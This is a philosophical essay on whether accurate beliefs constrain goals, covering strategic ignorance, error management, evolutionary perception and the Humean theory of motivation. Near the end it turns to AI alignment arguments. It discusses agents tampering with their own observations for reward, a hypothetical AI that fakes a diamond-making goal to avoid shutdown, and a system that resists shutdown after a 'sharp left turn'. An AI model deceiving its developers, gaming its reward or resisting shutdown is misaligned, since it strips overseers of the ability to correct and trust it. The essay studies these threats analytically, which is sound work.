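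Experiments on this idea came late. Von Hippel and a colleague told Scientific American that few psychologists knew the theory, and that most thought self-esteem or motivation was enough to explain why people overrate themselves. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier told the magazine that overconfidence may backfire in the long run. He also thinks the term "self-deception" is misleading, because no part of a person deliberately fools another part.

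### When one's later self has other preferences

A person may also have reason to keep information from her later self. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, model someone deciding whether to consume a good that may harm her later. She can learn for free how harmful it is, but her preferences are inconsistent over time, and she can't commit in advance to what she will do later.

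Suppose a night's drinking gives a woman pleasure worth 2 and later does harm of either 3 or 7, which she thinks equally likely. When she plans in the morning, she counts the pleasure and the harm in full. In the evening, she still counts the pleasure in full but halves the later harm.

| What she has learned | Harm as she counts it in the evening | What she does | Value by her morning standards |
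|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | Abstains | 0 |
| The harm is 3 | 1.5 | Drinks | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| The harm is 7 | 3.5 | Abstains | 0 |

If she finds out, there is an even chance that she will drink and lose 1, so in the morning she expects −0.5 from learning and 0 from staying ignorant. Carrillo and Mariotti call choosing not to learn in such cases strategic ignorance. Her evening self would rather know, since it gains if the harm turns out to be 3. In their model, however, she makes such choices repeatedly, and Carrillo and Mariotti show that her successive selves do better with strategic ignorance than when she learns everything.

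Information harms the woman only if it could lead her to drink when her morning self would disapprove, which happens when the harm is between 2 and 4. Suppose instead that the harm is either 1 or 9. The average is still 5, so she abstains if she knows nothing. If she learns that the harm is 1, she drinks and gains 1 by her morning standards, so learning the harm is now worth 0.5 on average. She doesn't need a false belief to stay sober in either example, because her even credences are enough, and they may be exactly right given her evidence.

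### When beliefs are pleasant or painful

Papineau's John, who never takes a test for an untreatable cancer, avoids information because it would distress him. His belief matters to him apart from anything he might do about it, so Good's theorem doesn't apply. But dreading bad news isn't always a reason to avoid it. Suppose John would feel a dread of 10 if he were certain he had the cancer, and his credence that he has it is 0.3. If his dread is proportional to his credence, it is already 3. The test would raise it to 10 with a probability of 0.3 and otherwise reduce it to 0, so it would still be 3 on average. Avoiding the test therefore spares him dread only if he can mostly ignore a mere possibility. If his present dread is only 1, the test would raise it by 2 on average. Even then, he should take the test if the cancer were treatable and the treatment were worth 20 to him, because the expected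 benefit of 6 would outweigh the added dread.

People avoid less frightening information too. In an experiment with restaurant-style meals, *Strategic self-ignorance* found that 58 per cent of participants chose to ignore free calorie information, and that those at risk then ate significantly more. The researchers argue that people who would feel guilty about overindulging use ignorance as an excuse. These diners apparently stayed ignorant so that they could give in to temptation, unlike the woman in the drinking example, who does so to resist it.

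People can more easily indulge in a pleasant belief when being wrong does them little harm. The economist Bryan Caplan uses this to explain political opinions. In a 1999 abstract quoted in Reason's *Rational Irrationality*, he treats irrationality as a good like any other, so people buy more of it when its private cost is lower. He thinks that cost is practically zero in politics and religion. Suppose a tariff would cost a voter 1,000 dollars, and her vote has one chance in ten million of deciding whether it passes. The expected cost to her of wrongly voting for it is a hundredth of a cent. If she enjoys believing that foreigners caused her town's decline, the pleasure is easily worth more than that. She would be much more careful about a car repair that cost 1,000 dollars. But if most voters think as she does, the tariff passes and they all pay for it.

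Economists often reply that voters' errors cancel out, since some people overestimate the benefits of immigration while others underestimate them. Caplan argues in Cato Unbound's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006) that the evidence is against this, because the average voter's beliefs are mistaken too. Another objection is that people who bother to vote may think their votes count, in which case their errors wouldn't seem harmless to them. But Caplan's explanation may not need voters to calculate whether their errors will harm them. Unlike a driver who is wrong about her brakes, a voter who is wrong about tariffs may never suffer a consequence she could trace to her mistake.

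When an error would do a voter little harm, knowing the truth is worth very little to them, so a slight preference for a comforting but false story is enough to make believing it better for them than believing the truth. The low stakes alone would not make the false belief better.

### Unequal errors and fixed rules of action

Some mistakes are much worse than others. A hiker who mistakes a snake for a stick may die, while the opposite mistake only makes him jump. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) compares this with smoke alarms, which go off over burnt toast because manufacturers make them sensitive enough not to miss a real fire. According to error management theory, natural selection may likewise have favoured beliefs biased towards the less harmful mistake.

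However, the hiker can be cautious without a biased belief, just as the guest with the nut allergy could refuse the cake without changing her credence. Suppose the hiker's credence that she is looking at a snake is 0.05, and that ignoring a snake would lead to 99 units of harm and a needless jump to 1. The expected harm is 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 if she ignores the object and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 if she jumps. She should jump, even though she correctly thinks it is almost certainly a stick.

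In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) work out the general rule. If the worse error is *z* times as bad as the other, an agent that always picks the option with the better expected outcome should guard against the worse error whenever its credence in the danger is above 1 ÷ (1 + *z*). This threshold is 0.5 if the errors are equally bad, 0.25 if *z* is 3, and 0.01 if *z* is 99. Someone who follows the rule will keep making the same kind of mistake even if her credences are perfectly accurate, so we can't infer a person's beliefs from her caution. A jumpy hiker may overestimate the number of snakes or the harm that a bite does, or she may be right about both.

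An exaggerated belief helps only if the hiker can't adjust her rule of action. Suppose she is built to jump only when she thinks a snake is more likely than a stick. With an accurate credence of 0.05 that it's a snake, she stays put. If some bias raised her credence to 0.6, she would jump and be safer. But the same bias would lead her to accept even bets that it was a snake, which she would nearly always lose. If she could lower her threshold for jumping instead, she would be just as safe without accepting those bets.

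McKay and Efferson conclude that error management theory depends on the assumption that something constrains people's ability to form accurate beliefs. Johnson and colleagues suggest several such constraints. Brains can't keep track of how likely every outcome is and how bad it would be, and a bias may be faster or take fewer resources than a calculation. A bias can also persist under selection if every small change towards a better design would first make the animal worse off. These constraints are plausible for animals, but they give no reason to expect bias in an agent without them.

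A well-known model of overconfidence depends on a fixed rule as well. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, imagine two individuals who each decide whether to claim a resource worth *r*. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both do, each pays a cost *c* and the stronger one takes the resource. Individuals misjudge their rivals' strength by a certain amount, upwards or downwards with equal probability, and each makes a claim if she thinks she is the stronger. The populations that survive depend on the stakes:

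- When *r* is more than 1.5 times *c*, everyone overrates her own strength by exactly the size of the error about rivals.
- When *r* is between a third of *c* and 1.5 times *c*, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist. A population with accurate views of itself can also last, but only if the errors about rivals are small.
- When *r* is less than a third of *c*, underconfidence can take over, though a mixture of very underconfident and accurate individuals is sometimes possible.

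If the size of the errors varies from one encounter to the next, overconfidence does better when *r* is above about 0.7 times *c*, and underconfidence does better below that. If nobody made such errors, the weaker individual would always give way, and there would be no fights.

One might expect overconfidence to work by frightening rivals, but in this model nobody can see how confident anyone else is. It works because some rivals fail to claim what they could have won. Suppose the resource is worth 10, fighting costs 4, and I have a 40 per cent chance of being the stronger. If my rival stays away half the time, whichever of us is stronger, my expected payoff from making a claim is:

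0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 10 − 4) = 5

So I should claim the resource even though I am probably the weaker. If I claim only when I think I am stronger, I claim too rarely, and overconfidence corrects for this. Johnson and Fowler accept that individuals could behave the same way by comparing expected payoffs, though the calculation would be much harder. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) find both this kind of explanation and the one that appeals to deceiving others incomplete. They think a theory of bias may have to explain how the constraints on decision-making themselves evolved.

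McKay and Dennett, in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, look for false beliefs that natural selection favoured for their own sake. They exclude beliefs that result from a breakdown, cases that are really cautious action, and by-products of a useful system. This leaves only positive illusions, which exaggerate a person's own qualities, control and prospects. Such a belief might help by changing what happens. A patient who overrates her chances of walking again may persist with exercises she would otherwise give up, and so may recover better than if she had known the odds. Wilson and Lynn (2010) think that adaptive belief systems rely heavily on false beliefs but that the case for positive illusions is weak. Even if McKay and Dennett are right, the patient still needs to know how to do the exercises.

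### Whether fitness beats truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues make the much more general claim that natural selection favours useful perception over accurate perception. Mark et al. (2010), who use evolutionary games, compare perception to a computer desktop, whose icons help people use the machine by hiding how it works. A theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021) supports the claim that a strategy that only maximises expected fitness does better than one that first estimates the true state of the world.

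Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, illustrate the idea with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. Suppose there are eleven levels of salinity, and that laying eggs at each level, from freshest to saltiest, is worth 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. The frog sees every pool as either red or green. It also eats fly larvae, which are worth 10 in the freshest water and one less at each level after that. Each colour then has the following average payoffs:

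| What the frog sees | Laying eggs | Eating larvae |
|---|---|---|
| Red for levels 4 to 8, green for the rest | Red 17.6, green 4 | Red 5, green 5 |
| Red for levels 1 to 5, green for the rest | Red 9.2, green 11 | Red 8, green 2.5 |

The first way of seeing groups the freshest pools with the saltiest, but it is much better than the second for laying eggs. It is useless for finding larvae. The second way keeps the pools in their true order and helps with both tasks, though only a little with laying eggs. If the two tasks count equally, the frog that sees the first way still scores higher, 22.6 against 19. But its advantage comes from colours that suit one task, and other tasks will require dividing the pools at different points.

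Berke and colleagues tested this by simulating the evolution of such colour schemes. They counted a scheme as accurate if it used one colour for the low levels and the other for the high ones. With a single task, the most common scheme after 1,500 generations was accurate in 8 per cent of simulations. With five tasks the figure was 12 per cent, with 200 more than half, and with 2,000 it was 97 per cent. They left out tasks like eating larvae, for which less salt is always better, because a useful scheme for such a task would automatically be accurate.

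The result depends on the frog seeing the same colours whatever it is doing. If the colours it saw changed when it switched from looking for food to looking for somewhere to lay eggs, it could have a different inaccurate scheme for each task. Berke and colleagues think human perception isn't flexible in this way, since knowing about a visual illusion doesn't make it go away, but they accept that this is controversial.

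Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a more general result about agents that use one fixed set of percepts for many tasks. Selection favours percepts that preserve the distinctions the tasks require, as far as the agent's capacity allows, while distinctions that never matter can disappear without reducing fitness. Such percepts resemble the value-equivalent models that are right only about what matters for planning. But Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, argue that in a changing environment, picking up apparently useless information increases fitness up to a point.

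In comments published by Leiter Reports (2019), Jonathan Cohen objects that even the single-task simulations don't show that inaccurate perception wins. Both strategies represent something accurately, and the one that represents payoffs wins. When the first frog sees red, it can take this to mean that the water is good for eggs, and it will usually be right. On this reading, the frog is ignorant of the pool's salinity but not mistaken. With only two colours, it also couldn't track salinity without losing the ability to track something more useful, so the case doesn't meet the requirement in Good's theorem that information be free.

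Hoffman told Leiter Reports that his group had already answered Cohen in 2015. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, another paper from the group, shows that payoffs almost never preserve structures in the world, such as order, if every possible way of assigning payoffs is given equal weight. The argument assumes nothing about representation, and the paper defends the equal weighting as unbiased. But there is little reason to think that real payoffs are like a random choice from all the possibilities, since eggs, for example, usually fare about equally well in two pools that are almost equally salty.

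### The delusion box

An artificial agent might falsify its own evidence. Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. According to Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), they argue that a reward-maximising agent will use the box because it can then receive the maximum reward of 1 every time, which is more than it would average without the box. Hibbard notes that their arguments are not complete proofs.

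Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward whenever its camera shows a clean floor, and it tapes a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. The robot has made itself ignorant about the floor, but it need not falsely believe that the floor is clean. It chose the photograph because it correctly predicted what the camera would show, and it may remember putting the photograph there. Since the camera will show a clean floor whether the real floor is clean or not, a robot that updates its beliefs properly will learn nothing about the floor from the picture. It would have a false belief only if it forgot about the photograph, or if its world model could not represent the difference between the picture and the floor. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalizes this difference by separating the reward a supervisor gives from the reward the agent observes.

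Some artificial systems deceive themselves without benefiting from it. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes a model that learns from an expert who opens one of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize, so the expert's choice is excellent evidence of where it is. When the model chooses for itself, it treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence and becomes certain that the prize is in whichever box it opens. It should keep a credence of 0.5 until it sees what is inside.

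Whether an agent wants to use the delusion box depends on what it values. As Hibbard explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Ring and Orseau expect an agent that seeks accurate predictions to use it too, because the box's outputs are easier to predict than the world. They think an agent that seeks new knowledge would not use it consistently. Hibbard proposes defining an agent's utility in terms of its model of the environment instead of its observations. Such a robot would gain nothing from the photograph as long as its model represented the real floor as still dirty.

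### Commitment and private beliefs

Some of these agents need ignorance or irrationality only because they can't commit themselves. If the man in Parfit's story could fit his safe with a timer that nobody can override, and show it to the robber, he wouldn't need the drug. If the woman could commit herself each morning to abstaining, learning that the harm was 3 would no longer make her worse off. If the harm might be 1, she could commit herself to drinking only if it is 1, and would then have a reason to find out.

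The car dealer's difficulty is that he can't lie convincingly. A system that could display confidence while privately keeping an accurate estimate would get the benefits of self-deception without the risk of driving a car with bad brakes. Its false statements need not come from false beliefs, and the same is true of a language model that misstates something it represents correctly. If others could inspect the system's internal states, it could no longer hide its accurate estimate, and it might face the pressure towards sincere error that Trivers thinks people face. But inspection could also help it make credible commitments, because others could check that it would keep them.

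Neither ability would make Caplan's voter more accurate, since she would still enjoy her belief about foreigners and lose almost nothing by being wrong. John would still dread the result of his test. The hiker would need a better rule for when to jump, and the frog would need more colours. The robot could keep an accurate private estimate of how dirty the floor was and still prefer to look at the photograph.

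## Whether goals answer to anything as beliefs answer to truth

The robot that tapes a photograph over its lens may have accurate beliefs about the floor. If something has gone wrong, it is in the robot's goal, because the robot wants a picture of a clean floor and its makers wanted the floor to be clean. But this makes the goal a mistake only by the makers' standards. It is much less clear that a final goal can be mistaken whatever anyone wanted, as a false belief is.

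Hume held that a goal can't itself be mistaken, and that any mistake is in the judgements that accompany it. Many of his followers would add that an agent's goals can be incoherent. Neither criticism does much to settle which final goals an agent should have.

### False beliefs and incoherence

Suppose a man wants, for its own sake, to find the Loch Ness monster. He can't succeed, because there is no monster, and he will probably stop looking if he learns this. On Hume's view, his only mistake is to believe that the monster exists. In *Une croyance nommée désir*, Engel (2015) sets out the Humean theory that beliefs and desires are distinct states and that any belief can accompany any desire.

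Incoherence is a different fault. Omohundro's example is a driver whose preferences among three cities are circular. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit to exchange anything it has for something it prefers, it loses 3 units each time it completes the cycle.

Coherence limits the form of an agent's goals but not their content. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can become coherent by reversing any one of those preferences. Three options can be ranked coherently in six ways, and each option comes first in two of them. With ten options, each comes first in a tenth of the coherent rankings. If the options are counting sand, curing malaria and starting a war, an agent that ranks the war first can be just as coherent as one that ranks the cure first.

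The standard theory of rational choice adds little to this. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) list its demands: credences that obey the laws of probability, proper updating on evidence, degrees of desire that average correctly over the possible cases, and acts that maximise expected utility. They say that these demands are compatible with Hume's view that no belief rationally requires a corresponding desire.

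Coherence doesn't make beliefs accurate either, but the gambler who trusts grey horses gets evidence at the races that he is wrong. Bostrom's sand-counter can discover that it has miscounted and count again, but nothing it finds on the beach is evidence that it should have had a different goal.

### Desires as correct or incorrect

Some philosophers reject this contrast. They hold that a desire is correct if its object is good, much as a belief is correct if it is true. On this view, a man who wants his neighbour to suffer for its own sake has an incorrect desire, even if he is right about every other fact.

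Most people would agree that something is wrong with this man's desire, but it may not be wrong *as a desire*. A shopping list that includes rat poison for someone's tea is wicked, but it doesn't follow that shopping lists as such have a standard of goodness, as the detective's record has a standard of accuracy. Papineau explained the value of true beliefs by ordinary moral and personal reasons, and the same kinds of reasons could explain what is wrong with cruel goals. The rival view also has to account for people who want things they don't think are good, such as a smoker who wants a cigarette and sees nothing to be said for it. Its defenders can call her desire incorrect, but they can't say she simply made a mistake about what is good.

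Even if goals have a standard comparable to truth for beliefs, agents may not meet it. To explain how accurate beliefs could change final goals, we need to identify a process that leads from one to the other.

### From moral truths to goals

The most ambitious proposal is that a sufficiently well-informed agent would learn what is good and then pursue it. The argument needs three premises:

1. Realism: some moral claims are true, and their truth doesn't depend on what the agent already wants.
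2. Knowability: an agent whose beliefs became accurate enough would come to know these moral truths.
3. Motivation: an agent that believes something to be good acquires a final goal of pursuing it.

If all three were true, capability pressure would push final goals towards a particular content, and the asymmetry claim would be false. Each is controversial.

Some philosophers reject moral realism because they deny that there are any moral truths, and others because they think moral truths depend on people's attitudes. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, describe a view of the second kind, Sharon Street's constructivism. On this view, the moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's actual moral attitudes. If our ancestors had evolved differently, our attitudes would have been different, and so would the moral facts. Constructivism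 therefore allows for moral knowledge. But if the moral truths that apply to an agent depend on that agent's own attitudes, an agent that started out caring only about sand might learn all of those truths and still spend its time counting grains of sand.

The objection to knowability comes from evolution, and Dale and Saad illustrate it with an example adapted from Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief may still be true, but you no longer have any justification for it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true. Natural selection plays the role of the pill in evolutionary debunking arguments. Their premises are that selection shaped our values and that it doesn't track moral truth, and their conclusion is that our values are unjustified.

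A belief about where the water is helps an animal only if it is true. But the belief that people ought to care for their children would have helped those children survive whether or not it was true. Street thinks there is no reason to suppose that knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if natural selection had led us to those truths.

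Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments "extremely controversial". One objection is that the arguments would also undermine too many of our other beliefs. Another is that they undermine only some moral beliefs. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, argue that evolution discredits egoistic values but not the value of universal benevolence. If that is right, careful thought might still lead an agent to moral truths.

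But there is a simpler reason to doubt that capability pressure would produce moral knowledge. The sand-counter could be wrong about whether counting sand is worthwhile and still count every grain. It may need to know what people think is wrong, so that it can predict who will try to stop it. But it can know this without having moral beliefs of its own, just as it can understand the physician's theory of black bile without believing it.

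The usual objection to the motivation premise is the amoralist, someone who believes stealing is wrong but isn't at all moved by this. She might say, "Yes, it's wrong, but why should I care?" Defenders of the premise can reply that she doesn't really believe stealing is wrong and means only that other people call it wrong. This may be true of some amoralists. But if a belief must motivate to count as a moral belief, an agent could know everything else about stealing and still lack the belief that it's wrong, and we would have no reason to expect it to acquire that belief just by becoming better informed.

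Other defenders claim only that a *rational* agent with the belief will have the desire, a weaker claim that Hájek and Pettit include among the versions of this view. The amoralist is then irrational, but she need not be bad at anything else, including theft. We can't expect capability pressure to remove an irrationality that doesn't interfere with an agent's other purposes.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that very intelligent systems would not keep arbitrary goals. But it grants that something could "perfectly map human morality without adopting it as a terminal value", or final goal.

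*A treatise of humean nature* defends a Humean theory that would explain why. On this theory, reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among the premises. Suppose a woman gives up meat after a philosopher convinces her that eating it is wrong. According to the theory, she must already have had a desire that made the conclusion matter to her, such as the desire to avoid doing wrong, and the philosopher showed her how to satisfy it.

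An AI system could have a goal of this kind. Dale and Saad discuss giving a system a goal that picks out its values indirectly, such as acting on whatever values the true moral theory endorses. Such a system would behave better as its moral beliefs became more accurate, but those beliefs would only fill in the details of a goal it already had. Moral knowledge would not improve the behavior of a system without such a goal in the same way.

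So the moral-knowledge argument would fix the content of final goals if its premises were true, but the motivation premise has to hold for every capable agent, and there is little reason to think it does. Moral arguments could still change a system's goals. Dale and Saad point out that a system might change its values after encountering a debunking argument, even an unsound one. If developers trained it without exposing it to such arguments, it could behave well in training and change once in use.

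Training the system on a few good debunking arguments might not be enough. François Jaquet has argued that our preference for our own species comes from tribal tendencies and is therefore unjustified. Dale and Saad suggest that a system that learned to accept this argument might also discard other beliefs with tribal origins, perhaps including the belief that friends and family matter.

These changes require the system's values to respond to whether it thinks they are justified, and many human attachments don't. A father who learns that he loves his daughter because natural selection favoured parental love doesn't usually love her any less. Even when a debunking argument removes a value, it doesn't show what should replace it.

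### Desire as belief about the good

If wanting something were the same as believing it to be good, there could be no amoralists. David Lewis considered a view close to this in *Desire as belief* (1988). His opponent describes a department choosing between two candidates for a job. One member votes for the candidate he would hate to have as a colleague, because he believes it would be good if that candidate got the job. A belief seems to have moved him against all his desires. A Humean can answer that he also has a calmer desire, for whatever would be good, and that this desire was the stronger one.

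Lewis then stated the opposing view precisely enough to test it. For every proposition A, there is supposed to be another proposition to the effect that A would be good, and a rational agent desires A exactly as strongly as she believes this second proposition. Degrees of desire, like credences, run from 0 to 1. Lewis called this the desire-as-belief thesis and argued that it conflicts with the standard rules for changing one's mind. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, set out the simpler argument that he gave in a second paper in 1996:

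1. A rational agent's degree of desire for A equals her credence that A would be good, both before and after she learns anything.
2. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is to her. (Bradley and Stefánsson call this assumption Invariance.)
3. So learning that A is true can't change her credence that A would be good.
4. But ordinary learning can put her in a position where it would change that credence.
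5. So she can't always satisfy the thesis and also update her credences properly.

This example illustrates step 4. A councillor has a credence of 0.5 that the council will build a bridge and 0.5 that building it would be good. She thinks that neither claim has any bearing on the other. A reliable colleague then tells her that at least one of them is true. This rules out one of the four possibilities, that both are false, and she spreads her credence equally over the other three.

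| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| The council will build the bridge, and that would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The council will build the bridge, and that would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The council won't build the bridge, but building it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The council won't build the bridge, and building it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Her credence that the bridge would be good is now 2/3, so the thesis implies that she should desire it to degree 2/3. If she then learned that the council will build it, only the first two possibilities would remain, and her credence that it would be good would fall to 1/2, so her desire should fall too. But according to Invariance, this news can't change how desirable the bridge is. Lewis kept the rules for updating and rejected the thesis.

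Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance instead. Lewis was working within Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which on its usual interpretation measures how desirable something is by how welcome news of it would be. Suppose a student thinks she is equally likely to pass or fail an exam, and values news of a pass at +10 and news of a failure at −10. If her credence that she will pass rises to 0.9, news of a pass is worth only +2, because she largely expects it, and news of a failure is worth −18. The difference is still 20, and she cares about the exam as much as before. Once she is certain of passing, news of a pass is worth nothing. So in Jeffrey's theory, learning that something is true generally changes its desirability, and Invariance contradicts the theory Lewis was using. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, also argues that Lewis relied on an assumption that is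 provably false given his own principles.

This is a good reply to Lewis's argument, but it doesn't rescue the thesis. Bradley and Stefánsson give their own counterexample, in which two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, with a credence of perhaps 0.99. Saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving only her. The thesis then requires a credence of about 1.98 that saving both would be good, but no credence can be above 1. If six friends had fallen in, and saving all six were six times as desirable as saving one, then under the thesis you could be no more confident that it would be good to save Ann than that a die will land on six.

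*David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* suggests, among other defenses of the thesis, restating it in causal decision theory, where an act's value depends on what it would bring about. The example also counts against this defense, because saving both friends would still bring about twice as much.

A better version allows for degrees of goodness. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person desires things to the extent of their *expected* goodness. If throwing a rope has a 0.8 chance of achieving 10 units of good and a 0.2 chance of achieving 20, she should desire to throw it to degree 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12. This deals easily with Ann and Bob. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. Bradley and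 Stefánsson defend a version in which the content of propositions about how good the world is changes as the agent learns.

Broome's thesis that desire should match expected goodness doesn't favour any particular goals, even if it is true. Broome recommends it to both Humeans and their opponents, who can accept it while disagreeing about what makes things good. Humeans think that people's desires ultimately determine what is good. If the sand-counter's desires determine what is good from its point of view, it satisfies the thesis perfectly by wanting each outcome in proportion to the number of grains it expects to count.

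Hájek and Pettit's reply to Lewis has a similar consequence. Lewis assumed that the proposition that A would be good stays the same regardless of who considers it or what they learn. If "good" instead means something like "I approve of it", the proposition changes with the agent's state of mind, and Lewis's proof fails. Lewis thought this reply won too easily, and Hájek and Pettit answer that it still succeeds. But on this reading the sand-counter's belief that counting sand is good is true, so making its beliefs more accurate wouldn't change its goal. Hájek and Pettit also describe theories on which only the expectation depends on the agent, while goodness is the same for everyone. Those theories could determine the content of goals, provided that neutral goodness exists and agents can know about it.

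Desire as belief would therefore replace only the motivation premise of the moral-knowledge argument. The argument would still need realism and knowability. Bradley and Stefánsson understand the thesis as a claim about rational agents, not about how actual agents work. They also note that if the thesis were true but every claim that something is good were false, a rational agent who knew this would desire nothing.

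### Goals framed in a discarded picture of the world

Accurate beliefs could affect goals even if there are no moral truths, because an agent has to represent its goal using concepts that learning can replace. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the result an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and then its goal no longer determines which states of the world are better.

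De Blanc proposes translating the old goal into the new model, and tries this on a very small case. An agent thinks it is in a corridor with four squares, and its goal is to stand in the one at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that there are five squares. De Blanc's program looks for a way to match the squares in the two models so that each model can be used to predict, as accurately as possible, the results of moving and what the agent will see in the other.

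In the best match it found, the end squares of the five correspond to the end squares of the original four. The second and fourth squares correspond to the original second and third, and the middle square is about equally likely to correspond to either. The translated goal assigns 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other square, as most people would expect.

The translation would have been less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand in the second square from the left. The same matching would make that square worth 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The old goal didn't determine the middle square's value, because the agent's old model had no middle square. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models, so other methods might well give other answers.

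In both cases the new model limits how the agent can carry its goal over, but the goal itself comes from the old model. Learning about the fifth square gives an agent that wanted the right-hand end no reason to prefer the left.

People sometimes go through something similar. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to reconstruct her preferences. If she went to church only to get to heaven, she has lost an instrumental goal in the ordinary way. But if she wanted to serve God for its own sake, her final goal has lost its object, like the goal of finding the Loch Ness monster. She might turn to nursing, politics or drink, and she can't work out which from the discovery that there is no God.

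*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues from changes of this kind that a reflective, self-improving system wouldn't stay bound to a simple goal it happened to acquire in training, such as making paperclips. Agents express their goals in an ontology, and greater intelligence changes the ontology, so the essay infers that intelligence and goals are correlated.

One reader objected that physics students don't usually change their tastes in art after an introductory course in quantum mechanics, though few discoveries do more to change how people picture matter. A defender of the essay could reply that the students haven't become enormously more intelligent, but that reply would attribute changes in goals to greater intelligence rather than to a change of ontology. Another reader pointed out, however, that gaining or losing a belief in God can change what people want.

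These examples are compatible, because the effect depends on which concepts a goal uses. The students care about paintings and friends, which still exist if quantum mechanics is true. De Blanc's agent defined its goal in terms of atoms, and the believer defined hers in terms of God. A goal about paperclips seems more like the students' goals than the believer's. So a change of ontology will disturb some final goals and leave many others unchanged.

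A richer world model can also make new goals possible. According to a comment on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, some goals don't fit into a model that is too simple. For example, a system has to be able to represent other minds to want them to be happy, but this ability lets it want them to be miserable just as easily.

The 2026 essay makes the bolder prediction that goals will drift in a particular direction. It argues that a system devoted to paperclips must keep translating between its best physics and an everyday concept of bent wire, and that in the long run it may lose to competitors that value intelligence for its own sake. Competition would then determine the content of goals, rather than anything the system discovered to be true. The essay doesn't estimate the disadvantage from translation, which could be tiny, and it accepts that a paperclip-maker could pursue knowledge and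 computing power as means to its goal. A commenter adds that intelligence may not always win, citing ants, which are very successful because they suit their surroundings so well.

Bostrom and Armstrong (2015, *Motivated Value Selection*) both expect most agents to protect their goals from change, so a system would also tend to resist the drift. The sand-counter would presumably try to keep its goal however its picture of the world changed. But suppose it learns that some of the grains are bits of broken shell. If its old concept of sand never settled whether these count, wanting to keep the goal won't settle it either.

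## The argument that training corrects beliefs but not goals

If learning more about the world does little to change most final goals, an AI system's goals will depend largely on how its developers train it. In item 21 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that training corrects a system's beliefs far more reliably than its goals. *AGI Ruin* lists his reasons for thinking that people are not on course to survive building AI much smarter than themselves.

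Writers on AI safety call a system aligned if its goals are the ones people want it to have. They say that a skill or a goal generalises if it still works as intended in situations unlike those in training. In these terms, the argument has five steps:

1. Questions about what the environment is like, how to find out about it, and what an action will bring about each have roughly one right answer.
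2. A system that gets these answers wrong makes bad predictions. These raise its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so training changes the system in ways that remove the fault.
3. Many different final goals are coherent, and many of them would lead a system to behave in the same way throughout its training.
4. Training responds to what a system does, so it doesn't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour.
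5. So when a capable system meets new situations, its beliefs and skills will probably still serve it well, but its goals may lead it to do things its developers never wanted.

Yudkowsky's own summary is that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far".

Suppose developers want an AI to make as much diamond as possible and reward it for each diamond. If it believes that diamonds consist of silicon, it will make none, and training will correct the belief. But suppose its final goal becomes calculating digits of pi, and it correctly believes that its developers will keep it running only if it makes diamonds. It will then make as many diamonds as an AI that wanted them, and earn as much reward. Defenders of the argument say that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong goals.

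They add that skills support one another in a way that goals don't. An AI that learns to plan ahead in one video game will probably do better at others, but it won't come to care more about diamonds. A half-learned goal also doesn't tend to complete itself. If the AI likes carbon atoms in general, that preference doesn't push it towards diamonds in particular.

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, compares good reasoning to a well that systems slide into from many directions, because very different kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately. Those lessons are useful for almost any goal, so learning them doesn't determine which goal a system has. He expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities start to work far outside its training and its good conduct breaks down. In his story, a company trains a system not to convince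 itself that bad outcomes are unlikely, and to let its operators shut it down. After the turn, the system still avoids wishful thinking, which would hinder it whatever its goal. But it starts to resist being shut down, because that would stop it from pursuing most goals.

### Beliefs that training does not test

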